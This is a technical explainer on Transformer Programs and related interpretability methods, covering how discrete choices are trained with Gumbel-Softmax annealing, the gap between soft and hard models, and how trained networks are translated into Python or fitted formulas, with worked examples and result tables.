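One of the programs checks strings of round and curly brackets. At every position, it outputs whether the brackets so far are balanced, could still become balanced, or are already wrong. A first-layer head copies the previous bracket, and a feed-forward layer reads it together with the current one. If the pair is "(}" or "{)", which are mismatched, the layer outputs 13. A second-layer head then matches the value 13, which passes information about the error to later positions.

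The value 13 is only a label, and training could just as well have produced 5. To learn what it means, a reader has to look at which inputs produce it and which components use it. In the second-layer head, fifteen of the sixteen query positions match 13, but position 3 matches a different label, 4, an exception the task doesn't require.

Another program solves the double histogram task, in which the answer for each token is how many distinct tokens occur equally often. In "abbc", a and c both occur once and b occurs twice, so the answer is 2, 1, 1, 2. A numerical head counts how often each token occurs. A feed-forward layer then outputs 4 for counts of 0 or 1, and 0 for anything higher. An output of 0 makes the answers 1 and 2 more likely. This rule is sensible but holds only for short inputs. The inputs here have at most eight tokens, so a token that occurs several times leaves little room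 for others to occur just as often.

### Word embeddings

In the algorithmic tasks, each token has its own value. This won't work for news text with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, because a predicate would need 10,000 rows. Friedman and colleagues instead learn factored embeddings, which describe each word by several categorical variables rather than one.

The program for finding names in news articles uses four variables with 32 values each. This gives $32^4$, or about a million, combinations, which is more than enough for every word to have its own. The embedding uses 128 coordinates per word instead of 10,000.

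Training determines which words share a value. One value of the third variable covers "at", "In", "Saturday" and "match", among others, and another covers "Australia", "France", "Spain" and "England". The second group is easy to label as countries, while the first is mostly prepositions with some words from sports reporting. The code can list the words for each value, but a person still has to decide what the group stands for.

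Factoring also limits what a single head can match. A gate reads only one of the four variables, and each variable sorts 10,000 words into 32 groups of about 300 on average. If "France" and "Spain" fall in the same group, a head that uses that variable as its key cannot tell them apart, even though the full embedding may. A feed-forward layer that reads two of the variables can separate up to 1,024 groups, but it must compress them into 32 output values.

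### The final classifier

The last step, the linear classifier, is not discrete, because its weights are real numbers. Since a categorical variable is one-hot, the classifier in effect looks up one weight for its current value. If $u_v$ is the value of variable $v$, the score of answer $c$ in a program with only categorical variables is

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_v w_{v,\,u_v,\,c}$$

apart from any constant. The in-context learning program has four variables with ten values each, and so 40 weights per answer. A numerical variable has one weight per answer, which the classifier multiplies by the count.

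On their slides, Friedman and colleagues describe the whole model as a discrete feature extractor followed by a continuous feature classifier. The Python version is still exact, because it can store the classifier's weights as a table of decimals. But a reader can't predict the program's answer from the rules alone. If one head finds a 1 and another finds a 4, the answer depends on which has the larger weight and on what all the other variables contribute. One two-layer sorting program has about 300 lines of code, not counting the classifier's weights.

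This hardly matters in the in-context learning example, because the second head already outputs the answer. It matters much more in the sorting programs, where the heads mostly provide only partial information about the answer.

### What each restriction rules out

Because a gate selects a single variable, a reader can describe a head in a short phrase, such as "compares the current token with the previous one". But the head cannot match on two properties at once, such as a letter and its position. A feed-forward layer can first merge the two into a new variable, but with $k = 8$ that variable has only eight values for 64 combinations, so most of the distinctions are lost.

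The rule of one match per row makes "less than" awkward. A standard way to sort in RASP is to count, for each token, how many others are smaller, which gives its place in the sorted string. For the values 0 to 3 the predicate would be:

| Query value | Key 0 | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

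Only the row for 1 has exactly one match, so a Transformer Program cannot contain this table. It can get the same count with several numerical heads. One head pairs each value with the value one below it, another pairs each value with the value two below it, and so on. A later part of the program then has to add up their counts. With eight values, this takes seven heads instead of one.

In preliminary experiments, Friedman and colleagues allowed more than one match per row by letting training make a separate yes-or-no choice for every entry. These networks performed about as well as the others but were harder to understand, which may have been because far more predicates were possible. For $k = 8$, there are about 17 million possible predicates with one match per row and about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ without the restriction. The researchers kept the restriction to make the code more readable,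 although "less than" would be easier to read as one head than as seven.

The tie-break also limits a head to the nearest match, so it cannot find the first match in the string or the one with the largest value. An extension of RASP addresses this by giving each head a score function as well as a predicate, so that the head reads the matching position with the highest score. Friedman and colleagues mention a construction for balanced brackets that uses this extension to find the most recent opening bracket at the same depth.

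Score functions were left out because they would make the code longer and harder to follow. Each query value would need a ranking of all the key values instead of a single partner, and eight keys can be ranked in 40,320 ways. A head's behavior would also be harder to draw conclusions from. Under the present rule, if position $i$ reads position $j$, then $j$ is the nearest match. With a score function, it would also mean that no other match scores higher, so a reader would have to consider the rest of the sequence.

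Hard attention also excludes averages, and transformers that use it can express fewer functions than standard ones. Finally, restricting numbers to integers in a known range rules out fractions and learned constants. If the numerical inputs could be learned freely, it might become impossible to list every input to a feed-forward layer in a table. The Discrete Transformer of Zhang and colleagues doesn't use such tables. It works with continuous variables, which its attention only moves between positions and its feed-forward layers do arithmetic on.

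### Adding positions to the counts

*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) loosens some of these restrictions. It keeps the gates, the separate coordinates and the predicates, but redesigns both kinds of attention head and changes the training method.

Their position-aware attention replaces the numerical heads. An ordinary numerical head that sums `ones` reports how many positions matched but not which ones. Lai-Dang and colleagues work positional encodings, some fixed and some learned, into the values before the head adds them up:

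$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j S_{ij}\,\text{var}^{\text{pos}}_j$$

Each position can now contribute a different amount, so the sum carries some information about where the matches were. This could help in tasks such as listing tokens by frequency, where position breaks ties.

This module can require much larger tables. With 16 positions, a head that sums `ones` has 17 possible outputs. If each position instead contributes its own amount, every subset of positions can give a different sum, which allows up to $2^{16}$, or 65,536, outputs. Exact code is still possible in principle because the number of outputs is finite, but the table for a feed-forward layer that reads two such variables could need over four billion rows instead of 289. Lai-Dang and colleagues do not discuss this module when they explain how they extract programs.

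### A gate between two kinds of attention

Their other module, uncertainty-aware attention, brings back the score functions that Friedman and colleagues left out. Each head computes one attention pattern from its predicate, $A_{\text{cat}}$, and another from a learned score function, $A_{\text{score}}$. It then blends them using a weight $g$ between 0 and 1:

$$A = g\,A_{\text{cat}} + (1-g)\,A_{\text{score}}$$

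A small neural network computes $g$ from a single number, which is supposed to measure how uncertain the categorical pattern is. This number is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $A_{\text{cat}}$ and a reference pattern $A_{\text{ref}}$. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M$, it is

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_j P_j \log\frac{P_j}{M_j} + \tfrac12 \sum_j Q_j \log\frac{Q_j}{M_j}$$

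The divergence ranges from 0, when $P$ and $Q$ are the same, to $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The head is meant to rely on its predicate when the divergence is low and on its score function when the divergence is high.

The reference pattern complicates this. It starts as a uniform distribution over the positions and moves during training toward the head's own categorical choice:

$$A_{\text{ref}} = \alpha \cdot \text{uniform} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{one-hot}(A_{\text{cat}})$$

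Here $\alpha$ is the training temperature divided by 3, so it falls from 1 to about 0.003. As it falls, the divergence measures the difference between the head's choice and something increasingly similar to that choice. For a head that puts all its weight on one of eight positions, the divergence is about 0.50 at the start of training and 0.001 at the end. By then it is close to zero for every input, so $g$ is practically constant. The gate may still affect how the predicates develop during training, but it can hardly make the finished network respond to uncertainty.

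Whether the code is still discrete depends on the value of that constant and on what happens after the blending. Suppose the network then keeps only the position with the largest blended weight. The predicate's choice has a weight of at least $g$, and any other position has at most $1-g$. If $g$ is above one half, the network always keeps the predicate's choice. The score function then has no effect, and a program that lists only the predicates is exact.

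If $g$ is below one half, the score function can override the predicate. Exact code is still possible, because a score function on two categorical variables is a finite table, but the program would have to include that table. For $k = 8$, the table has 64 real numbers, while a predicate has only eight pairings.

If the network does not pick a single position at the end, the result is not discrete. With $g = 0.7$, for example, a head might return 0.7 of the token 2 and 0.3 of the token 1. A categorical variable cannot hold this mixture, and the lookup tables in later layers have no row for it.

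The excerpts that Lai-Dang and colleagues print contain only ordinary predicates like those Friedman and colleagues use, such as one that pairs query positions 0, 3 and 4 with key position 7. The excerpts include neither the gate nor a score function, and the definition of program length counts neither. Lai-Dang and colleagues say the gate has its effect during training, where it leads to more general predicates. That explanation fits a gate that ends up above one half, but they do not report the gate's final values or how often the extracted programs agree with the networks. The listings might therefore be complete programs or only the categorical part of them.

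## Training discrete choices with gradients

A discrete choice has no useful gradient. For example, suppose a gate decides whether an attention head reads `tokens` or `positions` by picking the variable with the higher score, and the scores are 1.2 and 0.7. Raising 0.7 to 0.8 doesn't change the loss, because `tokens` still has the higher score. The gradient measures how the loss responds to tiny changes in the scores, so here it is zero and gives no direction to move in. A tiny change affects the choice only at a tie, where the loss jumps and the gradient is undefined.

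### Averaging over possible programs

During training, Friedman and colleagues replace each discrete choice with a probability distribution over the options. Every gate has one score for each variable it could read, and every row of a predicate has one score for each key value it could match. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The small in-context learning program has 6 scores for the gates of its first head, 9 for those of its second head, which can also read a third variable, and 100 for each of the two predicates. Training adjusts these 215 numbers and the final classifier.

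These numbers, written $\Phi$, give every possible program $\theta$ a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of all its choices. Training minimizes the average loss over programs drawn from this distribution:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid \Phi)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{(w,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[-\log p(y \mid w;\theta)\big]\Big]$$

Here $w$ is an input from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and $y$ is its correct answer. This average changes smoothly, unlike the loss of a single program. Suppose a program has a loss of 0.2 if a gate reads `tokens` and 1.0 if it reads `positions`. If the gate picks `tokens` with probability $p$, the expected loss is $0.2p + 1.0(1-p)$, or $1 - 0.8p$. Its slope is −0.8 everywhere, so gradient descent raises $p$.

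The average is easy to compute for one gate, but a whole network has too many possible settings, so training has to estimate the average from a few random samples. This brings back the original problem, because a sampled program consists of discrete choices, and slightly changing the probabilities usually doesn't change the sample.

### Gumbel-Softmax

The Gumbel-Softmax method solves this by separating the randomness from the scores. For each option $i$, it draws a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 and converts it into noise, $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$. If we add this noise to the scores $z_i$ and pick the option with the largest total, we pick each option with exactly its softmax probability. The method then replaces the last step, picking the largest, with a softmax at temperature $\tau$:

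$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((z_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((z_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

Once the noise is drawn, the weights $y_i$ depend smoothly on the scores, so gradients can pass through them.

Suppose a gate can read three variables, A, B and C, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the random numbers are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the noise is −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37, which gives totals of 1.81, 2.50 and 0.37. So B wins this draw, although A has the highest score. How clearly it wins depends on the temperature:

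| Temperature | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.000 |

At a temperature of 3, the head reads a blend of all three variables, which no real program could do, but the gradient carries information about all three. At 0.1, the head reads almost only B, as a real program would, but the gradient has nearly vanished. The derivative of B's weight with respect to A's score is $-y_A y_B/\tau$, which is about −0.05 at a temperature of 3 and around $-10^{-28}$ at 0.01. If two totals are almost tied, its size at 0.01 can instead reach 25. At low temperatures, then, most draws barely change the scores and a few change them a lot.

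Raising the temperature makes the gradients more useful but takes the network further from the discrete one that training is meant to produce. As a compromise, training anneals the temperature, starting high and gradually lowering it.

### The 2023 recipe

Friedman and colleagues lower the temperature from 3.0 to 0.01 over 250 epochs (passes through the training data), reducing it by the same factor after every update. It falls below 1 after about 48 epochs and below 0.1 after about 149, so a choice like the one above is practically settled for the last two-fifths of training. At 0.01, the softmax multiplies differences between scores by 100, the same factor that Tracr uses by default. The same relaxation applies to hard attention, so early in training a head averages over many positions instead of reading one.

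Each update uses a batch of 512 examples and one draw of the noise. With 16,000 training examples, a full run makes about 8,000 draws, a tiny fraction of the number of possible programs. The method therefore depends on each soft sample carrying information about many programs.

After training, each gate and each predicate row keeps its most probable option, and each attention head reads the position with the highest score. The resulting hard model is then converted into code. Friedman and colleagues evaluated Transformer Programs only after the last epoch, because earlier versions are still mixtures of options. They also trained standard transformers for comparison, and could keep the best version of those from any epoch.

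Friedman and colleagues train every algorithmic network from five random starts and keep the one with the best validation accuracy. For language tasks, they use three starts and train for 30 to 100 epochs. One algorithmic run takes only 5 to 15 minutes on a single graphics card, but the reported scores describe the best program found rather than a typical one. Even with slow cooling, all the runs can fail. On a longer version of string reversal, training found an accurate program only when they had set most of the attention choices by hand.

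### From Gumbel-Softmax to Gumbel-Sparsemax

Softmax never gives an option a weight of exactly zero. At any temperature, each gate still lets through a trace of the variables it has rejected. Lai-Dang and colleagues argue that Gumbel-Softmax also tends to get stuck in poor solutions, and their Adaptive Transformer Programs gradually replace it with a variant of sparsemax. This function takes the noisy scores divided by the temperature, $\tilde z$, and returns the nearest set of weights that are non-negative and add up to one:

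$$\text{sparsemax}(\tilde z) = \arg\min_{p}\, \lVert p - \tilde z \rVert^2$$

The nearest such point often lies on an edge or a corner, where some weights are exactly zero. For the draw above, sparsemax gives weights of 0.39, 0.61 and 0 at a temperature of 3, and 0.16, 0.84 and 0 at a temperature of 1. Below a temperature of about 0.69, B gets all the weight and the gradient for this draw is exactly zero, which is a reason not to use sparsemax alone. Lai-Dang and colleagues say that using sparsemax from the start gives sparser programs but lower accuracy, though they publish no figures for this.

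Their method blends the two sets of weights:

$$y = (1-\alpha)\, y_{\text{soft}} + \alpha\, y_{\text{sparse}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\tau_1 - \tau}{\tau_1 - \tau_2}$$

The share of sparsemax, $\alpha$, rises from 0 to 1 as the temperature falls from $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$. Zhang and colleagues use the same blend in the Discrete Transformer, lowering the temperature from $\tau_1 = 10$ to $\tau_2 = 0.1$ over 50 epochs. The temperature falls fastest at the beginning, so sparsemax has half the weight after about seven epochs and more than half for the rest of the run.

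Lai-Dang and colleagues tested the blend on the task of listing symbols by frequency, with and without their two new kinds of attention:

| Attention | Accuracy without blend | Accuracy with blend | Lines without blend | Lines with blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.44% | 73.61% | 1,334 | 920 |
| Position-aware | 76.26% | 75.01% | 1,028 | 939 |
| Uncertainty-aware | 77.34% | 78.25% | 896 | 850 |
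| Both | 78.62% | 80.80% | 938 | 894 |

The blend shortens the program in all four cases but raises accuracy only when the network also has uncertainty-aware attention. On this task, therefore, it does not reliably fix poor optimization.

### The discretization gap

The discretization gap is the difference in performance between a soft model and the hard model made from it. It exists because later parts of a network adapt to the outputs of earlier parts, including mixtures. If a gate puts half its weight on `tokens` and half on `positions`, one head can respond to a letter and a position together, which no discrete head can do. Once the gate reads only one of them, every component that relied on the mixture receives a different input.

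Lee and colleagues measured a large gap between a soft model and the program extracted from it, using a network for adding two numbers of one or two digits. After 71 epochs of a 500-epoch run, the soft model got 90.50% of complete answers right, while the program extracted from that checkpoint got 14.16% right on 5,000 examples. The program was scored only on the digits of the answer, while the soft model also had to fill the unused positions after them correctly. The program therefore had the easier test, so the difference in scoring cannot explain the gap.

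On the standard cooling schedule, the temperature at epoch 71 of such a run is still about 1.3. Many choices were probably far from settled, and rounding them all at once changed the network drastically. The network had the remaining 429 epochs to adapt, and the run ended at 56.12%, 34 percentage points below the soft peak. Gradual cooling still preserved much of the performance that immediate conversion would have lost.

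A run can also lose accuracy after solving its task almost perfectly. Lee and colleagues trained five networks on the double histogram task for 300 epochs, with extra examples containing large counts. All five exceeded 99.89% sequence accuracy while soft, but their final scores were 32.01%, 77.28%, 92.10%, 96.90% and 100%. A nearly perfect soft score is weak evidence that the final program will be accurate, so Lee and colleagues judge a run only by its final checkpoint.

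Kurach and colleagues ran into the same problem in 2015, when several of their soft machines worked almost perfectly but failed once they were made discrete. Annealing spreads the conversion over thousands of updates, so training can repair some of the damage along the way, but annealing still removes any mixture that no discrete program can imitate.

### When the structure settles

Zhang and colleagues tracked this process in the Discrete Transformer. At each epoch $e$, they made the choices hard, computed the loss and subtracted the soft loss:

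$$\Delta(e) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}}(e) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}}(e)$$

They also recorded how many of the network's reading choices already matched those at the final epoch $E$. If $p_r^{(e)}$ holds the weights of the $r$-th choice at epoch $e$, and there are $R$ choices, the agreement is

$$A(e) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\max p_r^{(e)} = \arg\max p_r^{(E)}\Big]$$

The soft loss fell first, and the gap $\Delta$ dropped slightly later, as the agreement approached 1. The delay was clearest on two of the harder tasks, which involve the motion of a spring and of a free body. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network first learns the right function with mixed choices and only then settles on a discrete structure.

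This matches the addition run, where the soft model was already good early in training, when its hard version was useless. In the end, though, the hard loss caught up with the soft loss on Zhang's tasks, while the addition network lost a third of its accuracy. One possible reason is that most of Zhang's tasks can be solved with short formulas, such as adding the last two numbers, and the networks that solve them usually have one or two layers. The agreement measure does not measure whether a structure is good, since it compares the network with its own final state and reaches 1 in any run.

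Slower annealing helped when the network was larger than necessary. With four layers on the spring task, Zhang and colleagues reduced the training loss from 0.0037 to 0.0000024 by lengthening the annealing from 25 epochs to 50, and to 0.0000004 with 100. They suggest that training needs time to determine which of the redundant components the network will use. The 500-epoch addition run shows that a long schedule is not always enough.

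### The same gap in logic gate networks

Differentiable logic gate networks, which mostly classify images, have the same problem on a much larger scale. They consist of gates with two inputs, and training has to pick one of the 16 possible Boolean functions, such as AND or OR, for each gate. During training, each gate outputs a weighted mixture of smooth versions of all 16 functions (for AND, the product of the inputs). Afterwards, it keeps only the function with the largest weight. The finished network runs very fast because it only evaluates simple logic and counts the ones in its last layer.

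In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) trained such networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Their default network has 12 layers of 256,000 gates. With the usual method, conversion could lower accuracy by about three percentage points, and the drop grew with depth. The weights of half the gates had barely changed from their random starting values, so choosing the largest weight for those gates was close to arbitrary.

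As a remedy, they add Gumbel noise to the scores and use a straight-through estimator. The estimator makes a discrete choice when computing the network's output and loss, but uses the soft mixture when computing gradients. Together, these changes cut the gap by 98%, left no gate undecided, and let training reach the usual method's best accuracy 4.5 times faster. In a separate test, noise alone narrowed the gap. The straight-through estimator narrowed it further but slowed training slightly.

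Yousefi and colleagues explain the effect of the noise with an approximation of the loss averaged over many draws:

$$J(z) \approx \mathcal{L}\big(\text{softmax}(z/\tau)\big) + \frac{\pi^2}{12\tau^2}\,\text{tr}(H)$$

The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scaled scores, and its trace $\text{tr}(H)$ measures how sharply the loss curves. Minimizing the average therefore favors flat regions, where the loss changes little when conversion shifts the weights.

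A closed gap doesn't mean that the discrete network is good. Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, proves that even a perfectly trained soft network can round to a bad discrete one when every gate puts almost all its weight on one choice. To illustrate the proof's construction, suppose 100 gates each put a weight of 0.99 on the constant 0 and 0.01 on the constant 1, and the network adds up their outputs. The sum is 1, so if the right answer is 1, the soft network is perfect. Rounding turns every gate into the constant 0, so the sum becomes 0, although a discrete network with a single gate set to 1 would have been correct.

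Sampling gives Transformer Programs some protection from this problem, although their classifier also adds up small contributions from many variables. If the 100 gates drew hard samples instead of passing on their averages, the sum would be 0 in about 37% of draws and 1 in another 37%, so the problem would show up in the loss during training. The protection is weak at high temperatures, because the samples are then still mixtures.

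Gerlach also compared ways of fixing gates before training ends, so that the rest of the network can adapt to them. In one of the smaller networks, fixing every gate at once two-thirds of the way through gave 66.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 64.6% for converting them at the end. Fixing gates one by one as they became confident gave 64.1%. A more careful rule, which estimates from the gradient whether fixing a gate would lower the loss, reached 66.3%, no better than fixing them all at once. Training the network for some time with discrete parts seems to matter most, and the exact order of fixing them matters less.

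### Remedies tried on Transformer Programs

Transformer Programs have used Gumbel noise since 2023. The remedy that worked for logic gates combines this noise with a hard forward pass. The experiments of Friedman, Lai-Dang, Lee, Zhang and their colleagues do not use a hard forward pass or fix choices partway through training. Both techniques could be added to the method without changing the form of the final program.

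Success with logic gates is only a partial guide to training Transformer Programs. In Yousefi's networks, each gate's two inputs are assigned at random before training, and training selects only the function. A Transformer Program must also learn which variables to read and which positions to attend to. If a hard sample early in training reads a position when a later head needs a letter, the whole program may be useless, and the gradients may be too noisy to improve it.

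Lee and colleagues did try three other changes to training, each with five random starts:

| Task and training method | Average final token accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Addition** | |
| Comparison runs | 91.61% |
| Penalty on undecided choices, longer training | 93.03% |
| **Listing symbols by frequency** | |
| Comparison runs | 81.78% |
| Their implementation of Adaptive Transformer Programs | 64.98% |
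| Temperature raised and lowered in three cycles | 55.38% |

On the frequency task, every run with either new method did worse than every comparison run, whereas Lai-Dang and colleagues found an improvement on the same task. Lee and colleagues wrote their own implementation and used a different network, so their result may not be a fair test of the original, but it suggests that the method is sensitive to such details.

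The penalty on undecided choices resembles a suggestion Kurach and colleagues made a decade earlier. With the penalty, three of the five addition runs improved, including the two weakest, and the other two got worse, including the strongest. These runs also had 500 epochs instead of 250 and were configured to use more training data, so the penalty may not have caused the improvements. The average final scores also don't show whether the penalty narrowed the gap between the soft and hard models or simply led to better soft models.

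## From weights to source code: exact translation and fitted recovery

After annealing, a network's choices are discrete but still stored as arrays of numbers. Researchers turn them into source code in two ways. Friedman and colleagues translate each component of the discrete model into Python, so the program gives the same answer as the network on every input. Zhang and colleagues record what each component of their Discrete Transformer does on sample data, then search for a short rule or formula that fits those records. An exact translation can be hundreds of lines long, while a fitted program may be a single line of algebra that only approximates what the network computes.

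### What exact conversion means

A conversion from a network $H$ to a program $P$ is exact on a set of inputs $D$ if

$$P(w) = H(w) \quad \text{for every } w \in D$$

For a Transformer Program, $H$ is the hard model, and $D$ contains every string that uses the training vocabulary and stays within the maximum length. The definition doesn't include the soft model, so an exact translation can do much worse than the soft model, as the one from early in Lee and colleagues' addition run did. The drop comes from rounding the choices, which happens before any code exists. An exact translation can also be incorrect, because it reproduces the hard model's errors. The best program for listing symbols by frequency gets 75.69% of tokens right, the same as its hard model.

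The equality follows from how the network builds up its variables. Each component reads a few existing variables and writes a new one, and the translation replaces the component with code that returns the same value for every possible combination of inputs. The variables `tokens` and `positions` start out the same in the network and the program, so the first component's output must also be the same, and so must each later component's, all the way to the classifier. This removes the need to compare the network and the program on every string, which would mean about 17 million strings for eight symbols and a length of eight.

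Whether a translation is exact can depend on which inputs $D$ contains. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), language models wrote the weights of networks that play the video game Breakout, and other models translated some of these weights into Python. OpenAI's Astra gave its decision units weights of 200 to 1,000. These units always switch fully on or off, so the code matches the network even on boards that cannot occur in the game. Claude Opus 5.5 used weights of ±3, and its network translates exactly into rules only on boards that can occur in the game.

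An exact translation can still be hard to read. Huang and colleagues show that even an ordinary GPT-2-style transformer has an exact translation into a dialect of RASP, if one treats layer normalization (a step that rescales the vectors) as linear, but they then have to simplify the result. By contrast, each component of a Transformer Program depends on so few values that a table of its complete behavior is short enough to print.

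### Writing the tables as Python

Friedman and colleagues start from the hard model. Each attention head becomes a function with one branch per query value, and the procedure merges branches that lead to the same key value. The first head of the in-context learning program has ten query positions, which give eight branches. With shorter variable names, they look like this:

```
def match(query, key):
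    if query in {0, 8}: return key == 7
    if query in {1, 9}: return key == 0
    if query == 2: return key == 1
    if query == 3: return key == 2
    ...
    if query == 7: return key == 6
```

A programmer would write most of this as `key == query - 1`, but the procedure doesn't look for arithmetic patterns. It works much better on the bracket program's head that looks for the label 13, where the code needs only two branches. In both programs, the library function `select_closest` applies the rules for ties and missing matches, and `aggregate` copies the value.

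Feed-forward layers become lookup tables, which the procedure also shortens. In the double histogram program, one layer separates tokens that occur once from those that occur more often. It can read two counts from 0 to 8, so its full table has 81 rows. Training chose the same count for both inputs, which leaves nine rows, and seven of them return 0. The procedure makes the most common output the default and tests only for the exceptions:

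```
def table(count):
    if count in {0, 1}: return 4
    return 0
```

This is exact for counts from 0 to 8. For a count of 12, the function would return 0 without warning, whereas the small neural network it replaced might have returned something else.

The network stores categorical values as index numbers, and the procedure restores the original symbols where it can. If a head copies `tokens`, its output is also a token, so the code can show a bracket instead of a 2. A lookup table's output has no original symbol to restore, so it appears in the code as a number, such as 13. Finally, the procedure removes branches that no input can reach. The classifier remains a table of real-valued weights.

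These steps shorten the programs considerably. The counts below include the basic library functions, and an automatic formatter limits each line to 88 characters.

| Task | Lines before pruning | Lines after pruning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 1,893 | 713 | 62% |
| Histogram | 324 | 160 | 51% |
| Double histogram | 1,309 | 423 | 68% |
| Sort | 1,503 | 635 | 58% |
| List symbols by frequency | 1,880 | 666 | 65% |
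| Check one kind of bracket (Dyck-1) | 9,975 | 892 | 91% |
| Check two kinds of bracket (Dyck-2) | 5,406 | 733 | 86% |

The shorter code has the same accuracy, because each step leaves the function unchanged on $D$. The bracket programs shrink most, probably because their variables have 16 values instead of eight. A table for two categorical inputs then has 256 rows instead of 64, but it often has only a few distinct outputs.

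Pruning shortens each rule but does not replace the algorithm with a simpler one. Reversing a string takes three statements in RASP, but the learned program still has 713 lines.

### Finding integers in a recurrent network

To get from long tables to short formulas, a method has to find regularities in the numbers. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, do this for recurrent networks with MIPS, short for mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis. Their networks read one number $x_i$ at a time, update a hidden state $h_i$ and compute an output $y_i$:

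$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i)$$

MIPS does not constrain its networks to be discrete. It searches for a very small network that reaches 100% test accuracy, then simplifies its weights. When $f$ is linear, multiplying the hidden state by any invertible matrix and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves the outputs unchanged. MIPS uses this to choose coordinates in which the weights look simple, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer.

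MIPS then looks for integers in the hidden states, which often sit at regularly spaced points when the task involves only whole numbers. For example, the states 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 equal 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, so MIPS relabels them 1, 2, 4 and 5. In other tasks the states form clusters that stand for combinations of bits. After relabeling, $f$ and $g$ become tables of integers or bits, and MIPS searches for the shortest formula for each.

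For binary addition, this produced the standard ripple-carry method. Each output bit is 1 if an odd number of the two input bits and the carry are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are. Some other programs are correct but odd. The one for a running sum starts at 884, subtracts every input, and outputs 884 minus the result, because training doesn't determine which hidden state stands for zero or whether the state rises or falls as the sum increases.

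MIPS produced fully correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model in January 2024, wrote correct code for 30 of the same tasks, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Michaud and colleagues had left out every task that their recurrent networks could not learn, so all 30 of MIPS's failures happened during extraction. In some cases, noise put a few wrong integers into a table, and no short formula fitted the table. In others, such as finding the most frequent number so far, the network used continuous quantities that have no integer labels.

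### How the Discrete Transformer works

The Discrete Transformer avoids the search for integers by working with real numbers throughout. Each variable in its residual stream is a single number. Like a Transformer Program, the model uses gates to choose which variables each component reads, and gives each output its own coordinate.

Attention only moves numbers between positions. A head uses one variable as the query and one as the key. The dot product of two single numbers is a poor measure of whether they match, so the head first turns each number into a longer vector by interpolating between learned vectors at fixed points on the number line. It then adds a learned bias for distance, selects one position, and copies the value from there unchanged.

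Small feed-forward units do the arithmetic, each normally reading two numbers and returning one. Limiting units to two inputs keeps the formulas simple but can make a task harder to learn. With two inputs per unit, a small two-layer network failed to learn the parity of three bits (error 0.47), although two units in successive layers could compute it. With three inputs per unit, the error fell to 0.000003. The final output is a weighted sum of all the variables, and training minimizes its squared distance from the correct number.

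"Discrete" here describes which variables the components read and which positions they attend to. The units still compute with real numbers and cannot be written out as a finite table, so Zhang and colleagues have to fit their code to data.

Zhang and colleagues use each head's attention patterns on validation data to test whether it reads the position a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest value in a recent window. If one of these rules holds in a large enough share of cases, the code uses that rule and leaves out any exceptions. Some heads fit neither rule, but these heads did not affect the answer in the benchmark tasks. Two further tasks, looking up a value by its key and averaging everything so far, required the researchers to add new kinds of operation, so the method depends on someone anticipating what a head might do.

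For each unit, they use symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits recorded inputs and outputs. Their software, PySR, uses a genetic algorithm that repeatedly alters and recombines candidate formulas. To assemble the program, they start at the output, drop variables with small weights, and replace each remaining variable with its rule or formula until only the inputs are left. The whole extraction takes from a few minutes to several tens of minutes per network.

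### A parity program worked by hand

One task is to output the parity of the last two bits: 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. In the printed program, two heads both copy the previous bit, $x_{t-1}$. One unit combines it with the current bit, $x_t$:

$$u = 3.57\,(x_{t-1} - 0.41)(x_t - 0.41) - 0.61$$

The output is then

$$\hat y = -0.56\,u + 0.17\,x_t + 0.17\,x_{t-1}$$

where the last weight is the sum of 0.10 for one head and 0.07 for the other. There are only four cases:

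| $x_t$ | $x_{t-1}$ | $u$ | $\hat y$ | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.010 | 0.006 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.474 | 0.995 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.474 | 0.995 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.633 | −0.014 | 0 |

Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$\hat y = 0.006 + 0.990\,x_t + 0.990\,x_{t-1} - 1.999\,x_t x_{t-1}$$

Zhang and colleagues present the result as $x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}$, which equals the parity exactly. Getting this formula requires rounding 0.990 to 1 and 1.999 to 2, and dropping the 0.006. Most of these differences come from printing the coefficients to two decimals, since the full program has a typical error of about 0.000001. The formula is therefore a very accurate but rounded description of what the network learned. MIPS rounds earlier, when it turns hidden states into bits, so its program for this task applies the exclusive-or operation.

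The program for a running total modulo 3 looks much less like anything a person would write. Let $s$ be the previous answer plus the new number. If we average two nearly equal weights, the printed code computes

$$\hat y = 0.896 + 0.155\,s - \frac{0.663}{s+0.59} - \frac{0.557}{s-2.53}$$

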